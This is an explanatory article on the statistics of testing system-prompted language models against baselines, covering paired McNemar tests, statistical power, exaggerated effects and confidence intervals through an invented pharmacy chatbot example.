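# Small samples and systematic bias in tests of prompted AI systems against baselines

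## How a prompted AI system is tested against a baseline

A large language model is a program that generates text a fragment at a time. Most products built on such a model begin every conversation with standing instructions, called the system prompt, which may give the model a role, fix the format of its answers or forbid certain content. In a prompted system, a system prompt or a scripted sequence of prompts shapes the model's behaviour without changing its weights, the numbers set during training.

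Developers like system prompts because an edit takes minutes and needs no retraining, but the edit may not work. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that models learn to prioritize a system prompt over a user's message in training, rather than being directly programmed to do so, and that this can fail. The researchers took the system prompt of a choose-your-own-adventure game, added between one and twenty simple if-then rules, and tested five models from early 2025 on it. Pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules increased, although no user message tried to trick the model or contradict a rule. The real system prompts they had collected contained about five such rules on average.

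*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers that make claims about what system-level instructions achieve, and found that the claims conflict. Some studies report fewer unsafe outputs when developers spell out values, while others report models that stay unsafe for their intended use despite explicit safety directives. Governments have meanwhile begun to treat system prompts as something to regulate. The US executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both address them.

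A regulator who reads a system prompt learns only what the developer intended. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, therefore argue that a safety assessment has to examine outputs and look for unnecessary refusals of safe requests as well as unsafe answers. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reaches much the same view from research on models that drift from their instructions in long conversations or under complex instructions. System prompts need testing because their effects can be large and hard to predict. In 2025, for example, xAI had to reverse an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok after the edit led it to make false claims of a "white genocide".

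### The steps of the test

The test usually begins with the system prompt, whose rules must be definite enough that a reader can tell whether an output breaks them. An output that breaks a stated rule is a violation. Mu and colleagues restrict their study to instructions that allow an objective pass or fail, such as "respond only in English", which excludes instructions like "be humorous".

Next the developer collects test prompts, the inputs on which the compared systems are run and scored. These sets are often small. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures a great start, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects, which show up even in small samples. That is sensible for a team deciding which draft to keep, but it is weaker support for a public claim of safety. Because the tasks come from known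 failures, the existing system is also bound to look bad on them.

The developer then runs both systems on every test prompt. A run is one output of one system on one test prompt. Models usually choose each fragment of text partly at random, so a second run on the same test prompt can give a different output. Anthropic warns that a task that passes once may fail the next time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also attributes variation to differences in hardware and evaluation procedure, and criticises the common practice of treating a model as if it always gave the same answer.

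People can label the outputs, but slowly, so developers mostly rely on a violation detector, which can be a keyword rule, a trained classifier, or an LLM judge (a language model instructed to label other systems' outputs). Finally, developers divide violations by runs for each system and compare the two rates. The baseline is the system the developer claims an improvement over, often the plain model (the same model with no system prompt). Anthropic, for instance, evaluates how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm without its system prompt, to get a clearer view of the underlying model.

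Mu and colleagues took some care in preparing the test prompts and grading the outputs for their benchmark. They wrote 239 test prompts by hand for 14 system prompts based on real ones. Some test prompts fit the system prompt's rules and others conflict with them. For example, one system prompt limits the model to writing sales emails, and the test prompt asks for an email to Apple's chief executive about a subscription that the user cannot cancel. GPT-4o declined and offered help with sales emails, but Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, broke the rule by writing the complaint. The researchers used GPT-4o to grade the outputs against a list of each system prompt's rules. Its grades agreed with their own labels on 94% of the 134 outputs they checked.

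### An invented example

In a made-up example, a pharmacy wants its chat assistant never to state a dose for a prescription medicine. The developer writes a system prompt with that rule, collects 20 test prompts, and runs the plain model and the prompted system once on each. A violation detector labels the 40 outputs.

| | Prompted system complies | Prompted system violates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
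| Plain model complies | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Plain model violates | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 3 | 20 |

The plain model produced violations on 8 test prompts and the prompted system on 3. The system prompt fixed six of the original violations, left two, and came with one new violation on a test prompt that the plain model had handled correctly. The drop from 8 to 3 is 62.5%, and the announcement was headlined "violations cut by 62%".

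The 62.5% reduction is calculated correctly, but it doesn't show how many test prompts the developer ran. A fall from 8 violations to 3 is a 62.5% reduction whether there were 20 prompts or 2,000. With 20 prompts, the violation rate drops from 40% to 15%, or 25 percentage points. With 2,000, it drops from 0.4% to 0.15%, or 0.25 percentage points. The headline figure also subtracts the one new violation from the six fixes, so readers can't tell that the prompted system did worse anywhere.

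### What the test is meant to estimate

The 20 test prompts matter only as a sample of the messages that customers will send. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, likewise describes the items of any benchmark as in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items.

The target can be written down. Let *P* be the population of inputs in question. For an input *x* from that population, let *p*₀(*x*) be the probability that the plain model violates the rule in one run, and *p*₁(*x*) the same probability for the prompted system. The quantity of interest is the average difference:

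Δ = average over *x* in *P* of [*p*₀(*x*) − *p*₁(*x*)]

A positive Δ means that the prompted system violates less often. The test estimates Δ by the observed difference *D*, which in the example is (8 − 3)/20 = 0.25. In a paired comparison, both systems answer the same test prompts, so the 13 prompts on which they agree cancel out. The difference comes entirely from the seven prompts on which they disagree, called the discordant pairs, and *D* can therefore also be calculated as (6 − 1)/20.

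Δ has no definite value until the developer specifies the population of messages, the model and the setting. The population matters most, and announcements usually leave it vague. Suppose the 25-point difference is exactly right for messages that ask about doses, only one customer message in fifty asks about them, and neither system ever violates the rule on the rest. The difference over all customer messages is then half a percentage point. Both figures are correct, but for different populations. The developer also has to specify the model's version, because a system prompt that works on one version may have little effect on its successor. The setting includes the length of the conversation, the tools available to the model and how much randomness the developer allows in its outputs. A result from single questions is weak evidence about how the system behaves on the twentieth turn of a long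 exchange.

### Random error and systematic bias

The observed difference *D* can miss Δ because of random error or systematic bias. Random error raises the estimate in some tests and lowers it in others, because another 20 test prompts from the same source, or another run on the same 20, would have given a somewhat different count. Systematic bias is the gap between Δ and the average result the developer would get by repeating the whole procedure many times.

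The standard error measures the typical size of the random part. For a paired comparison with *n* test prompts, *b* fixed violations and *c* new ones, the usual approximation is

SE = √{ [ (*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)² ] / *n* }

With *b* = 6, *c* = 1 and *n* = 20, the standard error is 0.12, or 12 percentage points, and the estimate is 25 percentage points. Because *n* divides everything under the square root, quadrupling the number of test prompts halves the standard error.

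Bias does not depend on the number of test prompts. Suppose the pharmacy's developer wrote the test prompts while revising the system prompt, and so unintentionally wrote the kind of question that the new rule handles well. The true difference is 25 points on questions of that kind, but only 10 on the dose questions that customers really ask. The figures in the table are calculated on the assumption that the developer keeps writing test prompts in the same way and that fixes and new violations keep occurring in the same proportions. The range is the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, which is too crude for serious use at 20 test prompts but good enough to show the pattern.

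| Test prompts | Estimate (points) | Standard error (points) | Rough range (points) | Contains the true 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 12 | 1 to 49 | Yes |
| 80 | 25 | 6 | 13 to 37 | No |
| 320 | 25 | 3 | 19 to 31 | No |
| 2,000 | 25 | 1.2 | 22.6 to 27.4 | No |

The large test has the same bias as the small one, but its margin of error is too narrow to include the true value, so the wrong result looks far more certain. The typical total error, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error, is about 19 points with 20 test prompts and about 15 with 2,000. Using 100 times as many prompts therefore removes only about a fifth of the error. Adding still more would not remove the rest, because almost all of it is bias.

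Anthropic advises developers to put volume before quality when they build a test set, and to prefer many questions with slightly less reliable automatic grading over a few that people grade by hand. This helps as long as random error is a larger problem than bias. Once bias is larger, adding questions mostly makes developers more confident in an inaccurate result.

Four weaknesses most often undo a headline like the pharmacy's, and only a shortage of test prompts is a matter of random error.

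- A small test has little statistical power, the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size, and may also throw up a difference by luck: could a useless system prompt have produced six fixes and one new violation?
- The choice of test prompts can favour one side: did the developer pick these 20 with the new rule, or the plain model's known failures, in mind?
- A violation detector makes errors of its own: how many of the 8 and the 3 would a pharmacist call violations?
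- The baseline can differ from the prompted system in more than the thing under test: would a system prompt that merely asked for short answers have done as well as the one with the rule?

### How often researchers report statistics

Reporting a standard error shows readers how much chance could have affected the result, but it does nothing about bias. Many developers do not report even that. Arawjo (2026) writes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that only 16% of over 400 published benchmark papers "report any statistics".

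The count comes from Bean and colleagues, whose version is narrower. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and searched titles and abstracts for papers on language-model benchmarks, which left 2,189. A language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers reduced them to 445. Of these, 16.0%, or about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A paper that only gave averages or described its data in numbers would not count under that wording, though most people would say it reports some statistics. The looser reading still has some basis in the paper, whose recommendations restate the figure as the share of benchmarks that "conducted any statistical testing".

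The figure is reliable only as a rough share. One reviewer coded most of the papers, and on the 46 that two people coded, agreement across all the categorical questions was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which repeats the count, rightly cautions that a missing test does not mean a reported difference is noise. Some of those differences are surely large enough to survive any analysis, but readers cannot tell which.

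The review also covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so it bears on tests of system prompts only by analogy, and Bean and colleagues note that their corpus leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Companies also make claims about system prompts in their own documents, such as xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which reports that adding a system prompt "sharply reduces rates of deception and political bias". It gives a deception rate of 0.43 on a public set of 1,000 questions that pressure the model to lie. If those questions count as a random sample, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so chance is a minor concern. But xAI does not report the rate without the system prompt, so readers cannot tell how large the reduction was.

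## Statistical power and the number of test prompts

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, two systems can disagree on some test prompts even when the system prompt has no effect. In the pharmacy example they disagreed on seven, and the prompted system did better on six of those. If the system prompt had no effect, each disagreement would be a coin toss, equally likely to favor either system. Seven tosses can come out in 128 equally likely ways. In 16 of them at least six tosses land on the same side, so the probability of a split at least as lopsided as six to one is 16/128, or 0.125.

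This calculation is McNemar's exact test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. The 0.125 is its p-value, the probability that seven discordant pairs would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, if the system prompt made no real difference. Researchers compare the p-value with a significance level, the rate of false alarms they will accept, which is usually 0.05. The pharmacy's p-value is above that level, so its result is not significant.

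| Violations fixed | New violations | Drop on 20 test prompts (points) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0 | 30 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 1 | 25 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 1 | 30 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 1 | 35 | 0.039 |
| 8 | 3 | 25 | 0.227 |

Five discordant pairs give a p-value of 0.063 even if all five favour the prompted system, so at least six are needed to reach 0.05. Six out of 20 is 30 percentage points, so no smaller drop can be significant on 20 test prompts. The totals alone, 8 violations against 3, show that the pharmacy's result is not significant, because they allow only splits of 5–0, 6–1, 7–2 or 8–3, and none of these reaches 0.05.

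The rough range of 1 to 49 points calculated earlier for the same data excludes zero, which seems to contradict this. That range and its corresponding p-value of 0.037 assume that the estimate follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption with seven discordant pairs. The exact test, by contrast, is too cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a "mid-p" version, which counts the observed split at half its probability. This version gives a p-value of 0.070 for the pharmacy. A 5–0 split would be significant under it, so the smallest significant drop on 20 test prompts is 25 points instead of 30.

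### Power and the sample-size formula

The significance level limits how often a developer announces an improvement that isn't there. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real improvement, and it is much higher for a 25-point difference than for a 5-point one. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a given test set detects with a stated power, usually 80%.

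To find the number of test prompts needed, give each one a score *D*: +1 if the prompted system fixes a violation, −1 if it adds one, and 0 if the systems agree. Let *f* be the share of fixed violations in the whole population of inputs and *g* the share of new ones. The average of *D* is then *f* − *g*, the true difference. Since *D*² is 1 for every discordant pair and 0 otherwise, its average is *f* + *g*, and the variance of *D* is

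σ² = *f* + *g* − (*f* − *g*)²

The first two terms add up to the share of discordant pairs, which is the rate at which the two systems disagree. The subtracted term is usually small, so the variance is close to that rate.

With *N* test prompts, the standard error is σ/√*N*, as in the earlier formula. At the 0.05 level, the estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is δ, estimates scatter around δ, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power that point has to coincide with the threshold for significance, so δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.80 × σ/√*N* and solving for *N* gives

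*N* = (*z* for significance + *z* for power)² × σ² / δ² = 7.85 × σ² / δ²

where the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. Left unsolved, the equation gives the minimum detectable effect of a test set of known size, 2.80 × σ/√*N*.

| Fixed | New | Discordant | True difference (points) | Test prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 35% | 25 | 37 |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 10 | 71 |
| 15% | 5% | 20% | 10 | 150 |
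| 25% | 15% | 40% | 10 | 307 |
| 4% | 1% | 5% | 3 | 429 |

The true difference is 10 points in all three middle rows, but the number of test prompts rises from 71 to 307. A system prompt that fixes many violations but adds many others is much harder to assess than one that only fixes violations, and violation rates alone don't show which kind a system prompt is.

The first row matches the pharmacy's 62.5% reduction. If the plain model violates the rule on 5% of test prompts, the last row is a fall to 2%, a similar reduction of 60%. Detecting it takes about 430 test prompts, while detecting the pharmacy's reduction takes fewer than 40. With only 20 test prompts, the chance of getting at least six discordant pairs for the rarer violation is about one in 3,000. This matters for safety because the violations that worry people most are often rare, and a few dozen test prompts reveal almost nothing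 about changes in their rate.

### What 20 test prompts can detect

If the true shares are 30% fixed and 5% new, the exact test has a power of about 0.32 with 20 test prompts, so the pharmacy's developer would miss a real 25-point improvement about two times in three. This power is the sum, over every possible number of discordant pairs, of the chance of getting that number times the chance that the split is then significant. The formula gives about 0.55, which is too optimistic for so small a test. With the 37 test prompts in the table, the exact test would have a power of about 0.70 rather than the intended 0.80.

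With 20 test prompts, the exact test has 80% power only if the system prompt fixes violations on at least about 37% of all prompts, even in the most favourable case, where it never causes a new violation. The plain model violates the rule on 40% of prompts, so the minimum detectable effect is the removal of nearly all violations.

The formula works far better on larger tests. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) simulated 500-question comparisons for which the formula predicted a power of 0.80. The exact test had a median power of 0.76. Kotawala also resampled real results for three pairs of models whose accuracies differed by 6 to 10 points. At the sample sizes the formula prescribed, an ordinary McNemar test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of 1,000 trials for each pair.

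A developer who does not trust the formula can estimate power by simulation. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. The developer assumes a difference and a rate of agreement, generates thousands of artificial sets of test results from them, runs the planned significance test on each set, and counts how often it detects the difference. In the paper's opening example, 65% of all people prefer one chat system to another. A test with 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, and a test with 25 people only about 30% of the time.

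Both methods depend on the assumed difference, and developers have reasons to assume a large one, since it reduces the number of test prompts needed and they tend to believe in their own system prompts. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, criticise the two usual ways of choosing the difference. Copying the result of an earlier small study also copies its random error. Taking the smallest difference that would matter in practice is more disciplined, but the true difference may well be smaller. They recommend using evidence from outside the study and repeating the calculation for several plausible values. Outside evidence on system prompts is thin because the literature that Neumann and colleagues reviewed conflicts, so a range of values is the realistic choice.

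### Exaggerated effects and wrong signs

Significant results from small tests tend to overstate the effect, because only a large observed difference can reach significance. With 20 test prompts, the observed drop must be at least 30 points. If the true drop is 25 points, all significant results overstate it, and they average about 38 points, 1.5 times the true drop. If the true drop is 5 points, with 10% of prompts fixed and 5% newly failing, about one test in 200 finds a significant improvement, and that test overstates the drop at least sixfold.

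Gelman and Carlin use the term Type M (magnitude) error for a statistically significant result that overstates the true effect. They measure it by the exaggeration ratio, the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. A Type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. Assuming unbiased estimates that follow a bell curve, they calculate that at 80% power, significant estimates exaggerate the effect by 12% on average and almost never have the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%.

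Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 Americans which reported that 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, against 48% for everyone else. The p-value was 0.015 and the standard error was 3.3 points, so only a difference above about 6.5 points could have been significant. But research on sex ratios at birth has generally found differences of around one point, and they expected any real difference here to be smaller than that. If the real difference were one point, a significant estimate would be about eight times too large on average and would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction. If it were 0.3 points, those figures would be 25 times and 40%.

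A test of a system prompt can have the same problem even with more than 20 test prompts. Suppose the system prompt fixes violations on 8% of inputs and causes new ones on 7%, a true improvement of one percentage point, and the developer runs 100 test prompts. Under the normal approximation, the measured difference must be at least 7.6 points to be significant. About 6% of such tests would find a significant difference, and nearly a quarter of those would wrongly show that the system prompt increased violations.

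Some statisticians doubt that these measures are the right response. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they help little in designing a study or interpreting its result, and prefers simpler tools such as the critical effect size, the smallest observed difference that could be significant (30 points on the pharmacy's 20 test prompts). It also recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of exactly zero. Gelman himself would not usually use Type S and Type M errors directly, because he doesn't want to summarise evidence by statistical significance at all (*More on my paper with John Carlin*, 2016). Neither objection disputes that if developers publish only significant results from small tests, the published improvements will be too large on average.

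### What a non-significant result means

Developers also use small tests to show that a change did no harm. Suppose the pharmacy later shortens its system prompt to save money and tests the short version against the long one on 20 test prompts. The short version fixes one violation and adds six, which raises the observed violation rate from 15% to 40%. The p-value is again 0.125, so the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference in safety".

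A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) point out that this problem is most serious in fields such as product safety, where people want to avoid missing a real harm. They recommend looking at the confidence interval, the range of differences that the data do not rule out. If the interval is narrow and close to zero, a developer has some reason to call the systems similar.

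In an equivalence test, the developer chooses in advance the largest difference that would be negligible, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. A small test therefore can't support a claim of safety just because it fails to find a difference. For the pharmacy, only a rise in violations matters, so a one-sided test is enough. Suppose the long and short system prompts are equally good: on 5% of inputs only the long one violates the rule, and on another 5% only the short one does. Ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points or more at the 0.05 level, with 80% power, then takes about 250 test prompts.

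### How often published comparisons have enough power

Card and colleagues examined this question for language models in 2020, mostly using GLUE, then a standard benchmark of language-understanding tasks. For each task, they estimated the minimum detectable effect against the best model of the time and compared it with the average improvement claimed in papers.

| GLUE task | Test examples | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
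|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |

The typical improvement on the three smallest test sets was too small to detect reliably. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements they collected had come from adequately powered comparisons. Most of the papers reported no significance test, and the researchers had to infer from other comparisons how often two models would agree. They also surveyed 41 papers, all from a 2019 conference, in which people rated the outputs of competing systems. In 69% of those experiments, the raters saw 100 items or fewer, which is close to the size of many system-prompt tests today.

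The benchmarks have since grown, but so has the number of models with nearly equal scores. Kotawala reanalysed two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models, and counted a comparison as resolved if the test had at least as many questions as the formula requires for a gap of the observed size. Kotawala compared five models in pairs on four tasks from the first version, and 11 of the 40 comparisons were unresolved. These were all seven gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. Every larger gap was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in the second version, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were unresolved. The count rose to six after an adjustment for the correlation between results on questions about the same subject.

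A gap has to reach 2.80 standard errors to count as resolved but only 1.96 to be significant, so an unresolved gap can still be significant. One of the four unresolved MMLU-Pro gaps has a p-value of 0.007, which most researchers would accept as good evidence of a difference. The other three are well short of significance. The counts of 11 and 4 are best read as the numbers of gaps that a second test of the same size might easily fail to confirm.

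*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reached a similar result on the older MMLU benchmark, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in a published table were not significant after a correction for the 36 comparisons that the ranking implies. The table gave only each model's overall accuracy, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test, which treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant. Publishing the result for every test prompt takes a developer almost no effort and lets readers use this stronger test.

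### How much pairing saves

Pairing helps when the same questions are hard for both systems. If two systems violate a rule at rates *p*₀ and *p*₁, the variance of the paired difference can also be written as

σ² = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) − 2ρ√[*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) × *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)]

where ρ is the correlation between their results. An unpaired comparison leaves out the last term. When the two rates are similar, pairing therefore divides the required number of questions by about 1/(1 − ρ). Across the 40 leaderboard comparisons, Kotawala found a median saving of a factor of 2.15. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks, which would mean savings of between 1.4 and 3.3 times.

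A developer can't assume the correlation will be as high as the median. In the pharmacy example it is only 0.23, so pairing reduces the number of test prompts needed from 47 to 37.

Kotawala presents the factor of 2.15 as a gain over the formula of Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and repeatedly describes that formula as unpaired. The description is wrong. Miller's section on power states "We assume a paired analysis", and the formula there is

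*n* = (*z* for significance + *z* for power)² × (ω² + σ_A²/*K*_A + σ_B²/*K*_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across questions in the difference between the two models' expected scores. It includes the term −2 Cov(*x*_A, *x*_B), which is the saving from pairing. The formula's other two terms are the random variation in each model's answers to the same question, divided by the number of runs, *K*. With one run per question, the three terms add up to the variance of the paired difference, so Miller's formula and Kotawala's are the same. Miller discusses unpaired comparisons in an earlier section, which gives a standard error but no sample size. Kotawala's 2.15 is a sound measure of what pairing saves compared with an unpaired formula, but it is not an improvement on Miller's formula.

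Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power requires 969 questions, assuming that the variance of the difference is 1/9 and that answers have no random variation. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. In a second example, with 198 questions and answers that vary randomly, raising the number of runs per question from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to about 7.5.

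Kotawala's warning about calculators applies to people who start from an unpaired sample size and adjust it by hand. In the example, two systems have accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, and the paired formula gives a sample size of 1,028 questions. Kotawala reports that two widely used tools, G\*Power and the pwr package for the R programming language, return 736, as does a formula in Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook on power. A user who multiplies 736 by 1 − ρ, or 0.7, to allow for pairing gets 515, about half the correct number. Kotawala proves that the shortfall approaches one half as the difference between the systems shrinks, but doesn't claim that any published evaluation contains this mistake.

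The factor of two arises because both results in an unpaired comparison contain random error. Comparing 65% with 60% therefore takes about 1,470 questions for each system, while comparing one system with a fixed, known rate takes 736. A tool that gave 736 as the number per system would be wrong even for an unpaired comparison, which is a reason to check Kotawala's account of particular tools before relying on it. A user can do this by entering 65% and 60% into the calculator. If it returns about 1,470, multiplying by 1 − ρ is safe. If it returns 736, the user has to double it first.

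### Calculating power after the test

After a test fails to reach significance, a developer may mistakenly calculate its power using the observed difference in place of the true one. The pharmacy's observed shares are 30% fixed and 5% new, which give the exact test a power of 0.32. The developer could then argue that the system prompt probably works and the test was too weak to show it.

Hoenig and Heisey show why this argument fails. For a given test, power calculated from the observed effect depends only on the p-value. A result exactly at the significance level always has an observed power of about 0.5, and a less significant result has a lower one. Low observed power therefore only restates that the result was not significant. Dziak, Dierker and Abar (2018), in *The Interpretation of Statistical Power after the Data have been Gathered*, say that reviewers should never request observed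 power and researchers should never report it.

Hoenig and Heisey extend the criticism to using the minimum detectable effect to interpret a finished test. Suppose a test of a shortened system prompt has a standard error of 3.57 points and therefore a minimum detectable effect of 10 points. The developer observes a nonsignificant 6.5-point rise in violations and argues that the true rise must be less than 10 points, because the test would have detected a rise that large. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 13.5 points, so the data do not exclude a rise of 10 points.

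The objection appears to apply to Kotawala's count of unresolved comparisons, which uses the observed gap to calculate the number of questions required. Kotawala replies that the calculation shows only how large a benchmark would have to be to detect a gap of the observed size, not whether a ranking is true. Kotawala also concedes that, for a single pair of models, the ratio of actual to required questions adds no information beyond the p-value.

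That reply is fair, but an observed gap is a noisy basis for choosing a sample size, especially when the gap is close to zero. On one of the leaderboard tasks, two models disagreed on 241 of 1,267 questions, split 121 to 120. The formula then requires 2.4 million questions, but it would have required about 30,000 if just four of those 241 had gone the other way. A developer planning a new test of a system prompt would do better to choose the difference to detect before seeing any results, for example the smallest rise or fall in violations that would change the decision to release the prompt.

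## Intervals, tests and repeated runs with fewer than a hundred prompts

The pharmacy's p-value doesn't show how large or small the true drop in violations might be, so the developer also needs a confidence interval. The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method, not any single result. If the developer repeated the test many times with fresh prompts and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. The method's coverage is the share that actually do. If coverage is only 80%, the intervals miss the true value 20% of the time instead of the 5% that users expect.

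For a single violation rate, the textbook method is the normal interval,

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*]

where *p̂* is the measured rate and *n* the number of test prompts. The formula assumes that the measured rate follows a bell curve, which is roughly true only if *n* is large and violations are not too rare. For the prompted system's 3 violations in 20, it gives −0.6% to 30.6%, although a violation rate can't be negative.

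### No violations in 20 test prompts

Suppose the developer revises the system prompt, collects 20 new test prompts and finds no violations. The measured rate is 0, so the expression under the square root is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This interval would mean that the assistant will never state a dose, which 20 test prompts cannot prove.

If the true violation rate is *p* and the test prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no violations in 20 prompts is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139. A system that violates the rule on 13.9% of inputs would still get a perfect score on this test one time in twenty. The developer can therefore claim, with one-sided 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 14%, or one dose question in seven.

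The rule of three is a shortcut for the same bound. After *n* test prompts without a violation, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The rule gives 15% for 20 test prompts, which is slightly too high, and 3% for 100. To claim a rate below 1%, the developer needs 299 test prompts without a violation.

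Several intervals work better for a single rate. The Wilson interval contains every candidate true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate. It calculates the standard error from the candidate rate, so it does not shrink to zero width when the measured rate is 0. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval applies the calculation above at both ends. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a statement of how likely each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, *S* violations in *n* test prompts give a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *n* − *S*) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

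| Method | 0 violations in 20 | 3 violations in 20 | Coverage at *n* = 20 if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −0.6% to 30.6% | 64% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 5.2% to 36.0% | 92% |
| Exact | 0% to 16.8% | 3.2% to 37.9% | 98% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 5.4% to 36.3% | 92% |

The upper limits for zero violations are higher than 14% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The normal interval has such poor coverage because a system with a true rate of 5% has a 36% chance of showing no violations in 20 prompts, and the interval then never includes the true rate. No method has exactly 95% coverage, since 20 prompts can produce only 21 different counts.

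### What simulations show

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on artificial data. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval for large samples.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. They then measured each interval's coverage, which is how often it contained the true value. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval covered the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size, and the exact interval was wider than necessary.

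Bowyer and colleagues describe the normal interval's performance as a fairly catastrophic failure. Its average shortfall was only 2.5 points, but that average includes many accuracies near the middle of the range, where the interval works well. It does worse on rare violations, which safety tests usually measure. If the true violation rate is 2%, the normal interval from 100 test prompts contains it only about 87% of the time.

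Arawjo ran a larger set of simulations on artificial data and on random samples from real benchmark results, with success rates as extreme as 2% and 98%. On the artificial data, the normal interval's coverage was 69% with 15 items and 91% with 100. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for a single rate, had average coverage of 95% and never fell below 91%. The exact interval's coverage never fell below 95%, but the interval was about 10% wider on average. That extra width seems acceptable for a public claim that violations are rare.

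The bootstrap did about as badly as the normal interval. This popular method builds thousands of artificial test sets by sampling the observed results at random, with repeats, and takes the interval from the spread of their violation rates. If the original 20 outputs contain no violations, neither does any artificial set, so this interval also has zero width.

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, and reports that no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage on paired yes-or-no data, even at 100. That holds for the artificial data, where the ordinary bootstrap reached only 89%, but on samples from real benchmarks it reached 95% by 80 items. The artificial data deliberately include very rare outcomes and very lopsided disagreements. Tests of system prompts often produce data like this, so the advice is sound for them, but a bootstrap interval from 80 ordinary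 benchmark questions is probably fine.

### Intervals and tests for a paired difference

The normal interval for a paired difference has the same defect. If the two systems never disagree, its width is zero. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary fixed violation and one imaginary new violation to the data and then applies the usual formula. For the pharmacy, the shares become 7/22 and 2/22:

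(7 − 2)/22 ± 1.96 × √{ [9/22 − (5/22)²] / 22 }

The resulting interval is −2 to 48 points. Unlike the normal interval, it includes zero, which agrees with the exact test. It is also more useful than the p-value because it shows how little the developer has learned. The system prompt may slightly raise the violation rate, or it may lower it by more than 40 points, the plain model's entire measured rate. If the two systems had agreed on all 20 test prompts, the interval would run from −13 to 13 points.

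Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which gave a p-value of 0.070 for the pharmacy. When the simulated systems were equally good, this version wrongly found a difference in 1.9% of tests on artificial data and 3.2% on real data, both below the intended 5%. It detected 33% of the real differences in the artificial data, against 28% for the exact test. That gain is worth having, although the mid-p version's false-alarm rate reached 8.7% in the worst case on real data.

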